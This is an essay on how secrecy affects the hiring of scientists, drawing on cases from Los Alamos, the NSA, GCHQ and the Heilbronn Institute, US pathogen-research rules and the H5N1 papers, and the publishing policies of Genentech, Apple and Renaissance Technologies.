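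Browne denied there was a general exodus. In an interview, Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000), he said overall attrition had not changed appreciably in five years. He thought private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets had done as much as security to make people leave. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, the laboratory's home state, blamed a similar mixture of causes in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000). Both men wanted the research money back, so they had a motive to stress the budget. Still, the evidence that security had a large effect is much stronger for researchers of Chinese, Indian and Russian origin than for staff as a whole.

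Accounts can conflict even about why one researcher left. Browne said that a young Russian engineer who studied turbulence had gone to the University of New Mexico because he thought the atmosphere at Los Alamos was wrong for him. The Fellows' report says that new restrictions on using laboratory funds for foreign nationals kept Los Alamos from hiring what appears to be the same man.

### Guarding less, and guarding it better

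Two reviews concluded that the crackdown had also harmed security. Former Senator Howard Baker and former Representative Lee Hamilton, who investigated the missing hard drives, wrote in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000) that the climate at Los Alamos was "incompatible with the performance of good science". They called for an end to the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that staff could report security lapses without fear of undue reprisals. The Monitor reported that scientists who believed a mistake could send them to prison were keeping quiet about mistakes.

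John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence who led a wider commission, argued in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the department had a few very sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science, and that trying to protect the ocean left the islands poorly protected. He disliked vague categories such as "sensitive unclassified information", which any local official could stretch. The Los Alamos Fellows had made the same complaint in 1999, writing that foreign staff were avoiding any subject that someone might later call sensitive.

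Advocates of tighter control have a case too. Browne himself told Congress in 1999 that there had been "an extremely serious compromise" of classified weapons information. *Senate Hearing 119-45*, from the current Congress, records a claim that former Energy Department researchers are helping China develop hypersonic missiles and advanced submarines, and that China exploited academic collaboration to gain their expertise. If that is right, the open research that attracts recruits can also pass expertise to a rival, even when nobody steals a classified document. Hamre's advice works only if officials can tell in advance which research to isolate.

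Open research at Los Alamos suffered more in the next decade. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) summarises Gusterson's account. When more disks seemed to be missing, a new director, Pete Nanos, suspended work for up to seven months at a cost of $370 million. The disks had never existed, and an inventory error had caused the alarm. The government then gave the management contract to a consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel. Peer-reviewed publications dropped sharply, and the government no longer considered the number and quality of papers when it assessed the managers. Gusterson is a critic of the new management, and the shutdown and budget pressure could also have reduced output. But managers could be expected to stop protecting time for publishable work once nobody rewarded them for it, even without a secrecy rule.

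### The NSA's summer programme

The NSA could not offer mathematicians an open laboratory of this kind, so it tried to reach them before they had chosen a career. In 1990 it started the Director's Summer Program, which brought talented undergraduates to its headquarters for up to 12 weeks to work on real, classified problems. The March 1994 issue of *Cryptolog*, the agency's internal magazine, reviewed the program's first four summers.

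Eight students passed the security processing in the first year. They spent two weeks learning decades of classified mathematics, then worked in one room with two of the agency's best mathematicians and a connection to a Cray supercomputer. By the tenth week they had substantially solved two of their four problems, which silenced the remaining sceptics in the agency. The programme grew to 13 students in 1991, 16 in 1992 and 17 in 1993.

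Many people at the agency assumed this was long-term recruiting. According to the magazine, it was recruiting, "but for mathematics, not for NSA". Two of the students from 1990 had not planned to go to graduate school, but both went on to PhD programmes. One had wanted to join the agency at once, but its mathematicians talked her out of it.

The NSA also stood to gain from this. The article warned that budget cuts would force the agency to search the whole country for mathematicians, and it called for "deep roots" in universities and a network of academic consultants who understood the agency's work. A student who went back to a good department could be a better recruit in five years, or become a consultant or a professor who spoke well of the NSA to students. She would also have seen the secret work before having to decide whether to join, which most people considering a secret job cannot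 do.

The students could still publish some of their work. In 1992 a team tested a mathematical question known as Golomb's conjecture, and its results were due to appear in an outside journal. The article about the programme is limited evidence of success, because the programme's own sponsors appear to have written it for colleagues whose support they needed, and it gives no figure for how many students later joined the agency.

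### Public-key cryptography, discovered in secret

Going without credit was harder for GCHQ's mathematicians, because they made one of the most important discoveries in their field and could not make it public. James Ellis, an engineer and mathematician at GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, but he could not find a mathematical function to make it work. In 1973 a colleague mentioned the problem to Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had joined GCHQ a few weeks earlier. Cocks solved it that evening, in about half an hour by his own account. His solution was essentially the RSA cipher, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised four years later. He was at home, where he was not allowed to write down anything about his work, so he kept it in his head until the next morning.

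Malcolm Williamson, a friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, tried and failed to find a flaw in the idea. By 1974 he had discovered the method that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ made no practical use of any of this work at the time, and it said nothing while the Americans won patents, started a company and became famous.

GCHQ released the story in December 1997, when Cocks described the work at a mathematics conference. Ellis had died a month earlier. In 1987 he had written a history of the discovery, which GCHQ kept secret for another decade. In it he called cryptography "a most unusual science", because most scientists want to publish first, but a cipher agency gets the most value from its work by telling as few people as possible. When Diffie visited him in the early 1980s, Ellis would say little except that the Americans had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. Cocks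 said later that people do not go into such work for public recognition. Williamson sounded less resigned, recalling that he had tried to get GCHQ to block the American patent but that his superiors did not want to.

These remarks fit Sauermann and Roach's finding that a good share of scientists would give up publishing without extra pay. But they come from people whom GCHQ had selected, who had stayed for years, and who spoke after they had received credit. Someone who minded the secrecy more might have left, and the rules would have kept them from saying why. Cocks and his colleagues also had a small audience, since the other mathematicians at GCHQ knew what they had done.

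### The Heilbronn Institute

In 2005 GCHQ and the University of Bristol set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, whose members spend half their time on problems set by GCHQ and half on their own mathematics, which they can publish. According to the university, more than 170 mathematicians have been members, over 70 of them research fellows, and Cocks is among the institute's contributors.

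Most fellows are early in their careers. The institute offers them three-year posts, mainly in pure mathematics, at Bristol, Imperial College London, King's College London and Manchester (Heilbronn Institute, 2025). Established academics can come for a shorter time. Royal Holloway, University of London (2021) announced that Professor Mark Wildon would spend a year at the institute on secondment. The University of Bath attaches a permanent lectureship to a Heilbronn fellowship. The holder does half of their research for the institute for three years, so they already have an ordinary academic job when the classified work ends.

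The Heilbronn Institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships*, an advertisement for posts starting in October 2026, lists salaries of £46,982 to £53,753, including a supplement of £3,500 a year "in recognition of the distinctive nature of these Fellowships". The supplement raises pay by 7% to 8%. Since only half the work is secret, a fully secret job at the same rate would pay about 15% more, near the lower end of Stern's estimates. The comparison is rough, because the supplement may also compensate for security vetting and the trouble of doing two jobs.

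The scheme protects fellows' academic careers more directly than the weapons laboratories did. Fellows keep adding to their public record, so universities can judge the open half of their work in the usual way and do not have to take the secret half on trust. Anyone who dislikes secret work can leave after three years and still be employable. In return, GCHQ gives up half of each mathematician's time.

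Pure mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. A fellow can publish a theorem about prime numbers without revealing which cipher she worked on. An AI researcher who split the week evenly between a lab's secret training methods and publishable work would find it much harder to keep the two apart, because the most interesting ideas for publication would often come from the secret work.

The institute has lasted more than twenty years, and universities continue to join it. Most of the praise comes from GCHQ's partners and the institute itself, and outsiders cannot assess the classified half of its work. The best-known outside criticism concerns the purpose of that work. In 2016 the press published a 2011 GCHQ document, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that described research problems at the institute, including how to find patterns in the huge quantities of communications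 data GCHQ collects. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol University working with the surveillance state* (2017) complained that the document had dropped out of sight after brief coverage, as some at the university had hoped.

### Mathematicians after Snowden

Snowden's first disclosures, in 2013, showed that the NSA and GCHQ were collecting data on ordinary people's communications on a vast scale. They also strengthened an old suspicion that the NSA had put a back door, a hidden weakness only it knew about, into a standard method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Mathematicians took this personally because some of them had helped to build these systems.

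Alexander Beilinson, a prominent mathematician at the University of Chicago who grew up in the Soviet Union, called on the American Mathematical Society to cut its ties with the NSA. He wrote in the society's journal that working for the agency should become as socially unacceptable as working for the KGB had been for many people in his youth. In Britain, Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh argued in 2014 that mathematicians could not treat what GCHQ did with their work as someone else's business. He said they could decline to work there, heads of department could refuse staff leave to do so, and mathematicians should at least discuss the issue openly.

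Defenders answered in the same journal. Richard George, who had a long career as an NSA mathematician, wrote that the agency operated under the law and that he had never heard of a proven weakness in a cipher it was responsible for. Others thought a boycott was misdirected, since elected governments decide how much surveillance to allow and the agencies also protect people from attack. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, went further and called it regrettable that the agency had continued to support the random-number method after outside researchers showed that it could contain a back door. He did not admit that the NSA had put one there.

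The two sides disagreed about surveillance, and secrecy made the argument much harder to settle. George said he knew of no planted weakness, but an agency that compartmentalizes its work would not necessarily have told him of one. Recruits who cared about the consequences had to trust the institution, and the disclosures damaged that trust, just as the Lee case had damaged trust in the weapons laboratories.

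Any effect on hiring is much harder to find than it was at Los Alamos. The American Mathematical Society did not cut its ties. According to its advertisements, the Heilbronn Institute expected to appoint up to 12 fellows at five universities for October 2025 and was recruiting again for 2026. But we can't tell from the advertisements how many people applied or how good they were. Los Alamos could see its losses because the same group of students had always done well in its annual competition, and one year none of them entered.

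## Dangerous-pathogen research after 2001

Unlike mathematicians who joined GCHQ, university biologists who study dangerous microbes did not choose a secret employer. But since 2001 the US government has restricted their work, because a terrorist could misuse it or an accident could release a pathogen. Most of the restrictions apply to handling microbes and running experiments. US officials asked life scientists to leave the methods out of finished papers only once, in 2011, and dropped the request about four months later.

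### Who may hold a pathogen

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone, using a forged letterhead to pass as a laboratory. No law barred him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces the US rules back to this case. Stephen Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the first version. Congress told the health department to list "select agents", the microbes and toxins that most threaten public health. From April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received them had to register.

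In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the CDC knew only about those that had sent or received it since 1997. In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. The act also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and most nationals of countries that the US regards as sponsors of terrorism. A June 2002 law required everyone who held a select agent to register, accept inspections and submit staff for background checks. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

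Scientists remained free to publish what they found. The National Academies noted that some people wanted the government to control research results and vet proposals as well, but Congress did not go that far.

It is hard to tell how much the rules improved safety. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But many select agents also occur in nature, where a trained person could collect them. The Justice Department also concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, whose staff would presumably have passed the checks.

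### What the rules did to research

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published the main attempt to measure the rules' effect on science, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and other work that the rules would not affect. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes infections but is not a select agent. They also looked at who wrote the papers and with whom, and interviewed researchers.

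The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002, but funding rose much faster. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive. If the same general increase affected all three organisms, the remaining rise is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

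The rules probably caused only part of the fall in papers per dollar. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not adjust for the kind of research, and that animal experiments in high-containment laboratories had become more expensive. He helped write the original rules, so he had some reason to defend them, but the objection is sound. A sudden increase in funding can also lower papers per dollar, because new laboratories take years to produce results.

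Researchers did describe added expense and delays. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the study, told Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that money was going on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, said it had taken her about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998, while newcomers now waited six to nine months just to begin training. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany.

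Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax. The decline for anthrax occurred only in research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. That would be surprising if the rules caused it, since they burdened this research least.

New authors entered the field after 2002, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, and the work spread to more institutions. But turnover also rose, and many of the newcomers did not stay. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed subject after their degrees. More than one prominent scientist publicly announced that they would give up working with select agents rather than comply with the regulations. Hensley, who stayed, called the regulations "the price of doing business". Casman's interviews could not show how many scientists left quietly, because she interviewed people still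 in the field.

The arrivals and departures are hard to explain, because the government tightened the rules and increased the funding at the same time. The newcomers could also still publish, so their arrival doesn't show how they would have responded to secrecy.

### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model human flu. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had done similar work, sent his to *Nature*.

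US officials referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. The board could not block publication, but it recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. One person involved told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, that they knew of no earlier request like it in the life sciences (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*). In 2005 the board had approved full publication of papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

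The editors would consider redaction only if researchers and health officials who monitored flu could get the full details. According to NSABB's draft report *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the government began looking for a secure way to share those details but had not found one by March 2012.

In January 2012, 39 virologists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop experiments meant to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days, but according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they stopped for a year. They were defending their work in public at the time, and the pause delayed their research but did not keep them from publishing their papers.

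In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The board reconvened in late March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's after some clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

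NSABB explained in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the danger looked smaller and the benefit larger. One author had made clear that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the animals caught it through the air. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to do harm soon, and that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's results were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the data.

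Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the government "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would run one. The two explanations are compatible. The board learned at the same meeting that the papers seemed less dangerous and that its first recommendation still could not be carried out, so its votes do not show which fact counted for more.

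### The Dutch export licence

Unlike the American board, Dutch officials could legally restrict Fouchier's manuscript. They decided that it fell under European export controls on technology that could help make weapons, so he needed a licence to send it to an American journal. Fouchier said that his work was basic research, which is exempt. According to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012), he regarded the demand as censorship and considered submitting the paper without permission, which could have meant up to six years in prison. In April 2012 he applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

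Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015, saying the lower court should never have heard the case because Erasmus already had its licence. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the state could require a licence for a scientific paper. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) includes an interview about the case with Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch science academy. He thought researchers would still have to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying.

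Van der Bruggen also noted that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. He had met Dutch and American safety requirements and had advised on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity. The dispute began only when he wanted to publish. The academy suggested a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

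### Why redaction failed here

Health officials in countries with infected poultry might need the flu mutations, whereas few people urgently needed whatever the NSA asked cryptographers to leave out under their voluntary review. Redacting the mutations would have required someone to decide who in dozens of countries qualified to see them, and to trust all of those people to keep the secret. Gregory Breit had managed this for uranium papers in 1940, but with a small group of American physicists whom he knew.

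The reviewers were also in a weaker position than the NSA, which knew which codes it used and which it wanted to break. The flu board had to guess how a virus that spread in ferrets would behave in people, and how easily a terrorist could copy the work. The board acknowledged in its draft report that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". With the board split 12 to 6, an author had little reason to believe that secrecy was necessary.

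The timing made matters worse, because by the time the board saw the papers, Fouchier had announced his main result and two journals had the manuscripts. The board wrote afterwards that reviewers should catch such problems early in the research. But the NSA also reviewed papers alongside the journals, so late review cannot be the whole explanation.

It may matter more that the bird-flu papers were what NSA officials would have called blockbusters. The NSA is not known to have ever had to try to stop a famous result that its authors and journals wanted to publish, whereas the flu board faced two such results at the start.

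### From papers to experiments

US officials responded by judging the risks of research when deciding whether to fund it, instead of waiting until publication. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review proposals for risky experiments on 15 pathogens and toxins. In February 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding work that would make H5N1 spread among mammals, including that the virus could arise naturally and that researchers expected to share the results widely. The department would therefore refuse to fund such an experiment if its results seemed likely to be too dangerous to publish, rather than fund it and have the paper redacted later.

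Laboratory accidents led to the next restriction. In 2014 government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review system. One group of scientists had wanted to curtail such work until someone measured the risks, while another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, had argued that researchers could do it safely and that nobody could accurately predict its benefits.

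A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and on 20 July 2026 it replaced the 2024 policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes if it could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any harmful microbe or toxin, whereas earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. A single independent board must review borderline projects, if possible within 90 days. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science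 funding for up to five years.

The policy counts an information hazard among the harms that make research dangerous, but it places few requirements on publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" stricter review. Purely computational work, including designing new organisms on a computer, is still legal to fund unless it involves a country or institution on a government list of concern.

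Critics mainly object that the policy is vague. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believed the policy was meant to scare people away from infectious-disease research in general. The feature reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026.

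### Moving abroad or leaving the field

There is little evidence that American restrictions drove this research abroad. The work was already international, since Fouchier did his experiments in Rotterdam with American money. But when the virologists ended their pause in January 2013, groups in countries with settled rules could restart first, because the US health department had not yet issued its conditions for funding.

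Researchers can also avoid some of the 2026 policy's restrictions by using private money. The policy governs federal funding, and banning privately funded experiments would take further legislation or regulation. A university that takes federal life-science money must report risky private projects to its main funding agency each year, which makes them hard to hide. A company with no federal grants doesn't have to report anything, though under the policy it may lose future contracts if it ignores the rules.

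Some researchers whose projects stopped in 2025 will probably switch to safer microbes rather than emigrate or resign. They will keep publishing, so a count of people leaving science would miss them. Dias and colleagues noticed the turnover after 2002 only because they tracked authors by organism and had *Klebsiella* for comparison.

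## Genentech, Apple and Renaissance Technologies

Governments prompted the limits on cryptography and pathogen research, whereas companies choose their own secrecy, usually for commercial reasons. They too have to recruit scientists who could work in universities instead. The biotechnology firm Genentech let its scientists publish almost from the start. Apple kept its AI research secret until 2016. The investment firm Renaissance Technologies has never disclosed its trading methods, yet eminent mathematicians have gone to work there. None of the three defended its secrecy as a way to protect the public, so recruits had no moral reason to accept it.

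### Patent first, then publish

In 1976 the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech with Herbert Boyer, a University of California scientist who had helped invent gene splicing, to make human proteins in bacteria. Most big drug companies were then reluctant to let their scientists publish. In the DNA Learning Center's *Genentech's company policy, Herbert Boyer*, Boyer recalls that he did not know the scientists in those firms because "you didn't read about what they did". He wanted Genentech's young recruits to have the right to publish so that their peers would recognise their work, though Swanson was "a little recalcitrant" about it.

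They agreed that when a Genentech scientist had a result to publish, the company's patent attorneys had to file an application promptly, and then the paper could go out. Boyer did not want the company to hold back a result for two years. Filing had to come first because in most countries an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent. A patent's owner has to describe the invention publicly and in return can stop others from making, using or selling it for a fixed number of years. So once Genentech had filed, it gave up little by letting its scientists describe the same work in a journal.

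Genentech first followed this order with somatostatin, a small human hormone. Swanson wanted to start with insulin, which had a large market, but the scientists he was paying at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles insisted on a simpler molecule. Genentech's lawyer, Thomas Kiley, describes the work in *Transcript of a Research Interview* (Kiley, 2013). City of Hope made the DNA and Boyer's university laboratory put it into bacteria, but the bacteria seemed to destroy the hormone as fast as they made it. Arthur Riggs of City of Hope then thought of attaching the hormone to a larger bacterial protein and cutting it free afterwards.

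Kiley questioned people in both laboratories to decide what they had invented, and found three separate inventions: making a foreign protein under the control of the microbe's own genetic switches, building the gene from the codons (three-letter DNA sequences) that bacteria use most, and Riggs's removable attachment. Genentech filed its applications, announced the result on 2 December 1977 and published it in *Science* that month, about four months after the experiment succeeded in August. The discoverers of plutonium had waited five years to publish.

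Those authors mostly worked for universities and hospitals and would have expected to publish anyway. The policy mattered more from 1978, when Swanson opened a laboratory and had to persuade scientists to leave academia. *Robert Arthur Swanson*, a collection of biographical material that draws on the historian Sally Smith Hughes's 2011 book about Genentech, describes the right to publish as part of his effort to attract them. In an interview with Hughes, Swanson quoted Boyer's prediction about academic scientists: "If we let them publish, they'll come."

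### How much Genentech gave away

Publishing in 1977 was riskier than it looks now, because nobody knew whether an engineered microbe could be patented. The US Patent Office had rejected such a claim, and the Supreme Court did not rule in inventors' favour until 1980. Kiley therefore wrote contracts that required the drug company Eli Lilly and the Swedish firm KabiGen to pay royalties for 20 years on products made with Genentech's microbes, whether or not any patent was issued.

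Readers of *Science* learned how Genentech had made its microbe, but they lacked the microbe itself and practical skills that no paper taught. Dennis Kleid, Genentech's fifth employee, described this problem to Hughes in *Scientist and Patent Agent at Genentech* (Kleid, 2002). As a graduate student in Pittsburgh, he had struggled to join pieces of DNA because a trace of moisture ruined the reaction. The leading laboratory, at MIT, had published a great deal on the chemistry, but he did not see the equipment it used to keep water out until he visited. He then realised he had been "using all the wrong things".

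Genentech did not publish everything either. Young, who ran its manufacturing, told Hughes that the company patented some of the nutrient mixtures it developed for growing cells and kept others as trade secrets. A patent protected a factory process less well than a drug on sale, because a rival could copy the process in private and Genentech would struggle to prove it. This secrecy probably did little harm to recruitment, because the academic scientists Genentech most wanted made their names by discovering genes and proteins.

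### Why scientists joined Genentech

Genentech credits publishing for much of its hiring. In *The Paper*, an article on the company's website, the biochemist Vishva Dixit says he followed Genentech's papers from the early 1980s and joined in 1997 because of the science in them. He thinks no amount of money would persuade the greatest discoverers to leave universities, because they want to make their mark on history. Genentech named everyone involved on its papers, including postdocs, when most papers in the field named two or three people. Between 1981 and 1992, its papers were cited more often on average than those of any academic institution except MIT.

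Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm that backed Genentech, also describes the promise of freedom to publish as a new way of attracting scientists. Both companies are describing their own success, and Genentech quotes only people who came and stayed. George Rathmann, who co-founded the rival firm Amgen and had less reason to flatter, said in Swanson's *New York Times* obituary that Swanson had "legitimized the idea that these academics could be participants in a company".

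However, the early employees had other reasons to join Genentech. Kleid preferred industry because academics spent so much time raising money and universities had few posts in molecular biology. At the Stanford Research Institute, he had to raise all his funding through grants. He knew about Genentech from a friend in Boyer's laboratory. David Goeddel, who became one of Genentech's best-known scientists, had joined Kleid's group at the institute mainly to be near Yosemite, where he climbed. Dorey (1999) notes in a newspaper article about Swanson that scientists also received stock options. Genentech went public in October 1980 and raised $35 million.

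Genentech also had few competitors for these people. Kiley thought public controversy over gene splicing had made the big drug companies hold back. Staff could also talk freely across departments. Gower, who joined to work on the business side, had spent a decade in the drug industry without a researcher ever asking him about the market for a product. At Genentech the scientists asked, and research assistants argued with him about prices. He contrasted this with the "highly compartmentalized" way drug firms worked.

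It is therefore hard to say how many scientists the publishing rule attracted. It probably worked by removing an objection to joining, since a young biologist could try Genentech and return to a university with a publication record that any hiring committee could read. The rule lasted, and Genentech has averaged more than 200 papers a year since its founding. Young believes that when the Swiss drug company Roche bought 60% of Genentech in 1990, it valued the research organisation above everything else, and at first Roche employees needed permission from both chief executives even to visit.

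### Apple opens its AI research

In October 2015 Bloomberg reported that Apple's long-standing secrecy about its research was hurting its work on AI. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple's extreme secrecy retarding its artificial intelligence work* (2015), which quotes the report at length, Apple researchers had attended the field's main conference in Montreal the year before without naming their employer unless asked. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy". AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* adds that Apple's AI teams had published no papers, had to lock their offices whenever they went out, and were not told what similar teams inside the company were doing.

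*Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development*, a blog post by pbokelly (2015), reproduces the part of the report about recruits. Yoshua Bengio, a modern AI pioneer at the University of Montreal, said that strong researchers considering a job ask whom they will work with, how much freedom they will have, and whether they will remain part of the scientific community. Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, said that top students cared most about being able to publish and keep a presence in the field.

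Some of Apple's critics worked for its competitors. Sergey Levine, who said "It's very hard to do science like that", was at Google, which had just announced a residency programme built around AI research and publication. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* cites a warning from Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, that a closed approach could hinder hiring. Google and Facebook were recruiting the same people as Apple and gained if students thought badly of it. The professors were more neutral, though they too benefit when companies publish.

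In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as director of AI research. On 5 December he told a conference in Barcelona that Apple's AI researchers could now publish. His slide, quoted in domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016), read "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes." SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that the aim of the change was to attract and keep talent.

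Apple's first paper appeared later that month and described a way of training image-recognition software on computer-generated pictures. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) gives the submission date as 15 November, three weeks before Salakhutdinov's announcement, so Apple had already changed its practice by then.

In July 2017 Apple started an online research journal, the *Apple Machine Learning Journal*. Several early articles credited a team, such as the Siri Team, instead of individual researchers. Such articles demonstrate that Apple does good research, which may help it recruit, but they give the researchers little to show a future employer. Genentech, by contrast, had named everyone. Apple's staff did, however, publish conference papers under their own names.

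### What publishing could not do for Apple

Apple later hired several prominent researchers. John Giannandrea, who had run AI and search at Google, joined in 2018. Ian Goodfellow, who invented a widely used method for generating images, followed in 2019, and Samy Bengio, another senior Google researcher, in 2021. There is no way to know whether any of them would have refused to join the Apple of 2015. By the time it hired them, Apple was spending heavily on AI and the whole field was growing, so it would have hired more researchers under any publishing policy.

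The departures are more informative, because some of the people who left gave reasons. Goodfellow resigned in 2022 over Apple's demand that staff return to the office. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's own large language models, left for Meta. Bloomberg put his pay package at more than $200 million over several years, and several colleagues followed him. By then Apple was publishing detailed technical papers on those models, but it was also considering outside companies' models for Siri, which hurt morale on Pang's team. Apple announced Giannandrea's retirement in December 2025, and in January 2026 Apple and Google said that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri.

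None of these reported reasons concerned the right to publish. Researchers who build language models want their company to use them, and Apple's product strategy had put that in doubt just as Meta was making very large offers. The losses fit the view that a ban on publishing deters recruits but permission to publish does little to keep them from leaving. They also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers never cared about publishing as much as critics believed in 2015. Figures on how many good candidates turned Apple down before and after 2016 would help decide between the two, but Apple does not release them.

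### How Renaissance hires without publishing

Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance, had worked in a secret institution himself. In the 1960s he joined the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Princeton, where he spent half his time breaking codes for the NSA and half on his own mathematics, the same split that the Heilbronn Institute uses today. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) recounts that he published an important geometry paper there in 1968. IDA's president fired him after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War. Simons then built up the mathematics department at Stony Brook University on Long Island, and left in the late 1970s to trade currencies and commodities.

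Simons recruited from both IDA and Stony Brook, as the Simons Foundation's *Science Lives* (2012) notes. Leonard Baum, who had helped invent a standard method for finding hidden patterns in sequences of data, came from IDA, as did the cryptologist Nick Patterson in 1993. Simons had also first met Elwyn Berlekamp, who rebuilt the firm's trading system in 1989, at IDA. James Ax, a prize-winning number theorist, came from Stony Brook. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who joined in 1993, had worked on language technology at IBM. Several of these men had made their names in open research before they joined, so secrecy harmed their careers less than it would have harmed a new PhD's, and the code-breakers had already shown that they could work under it.

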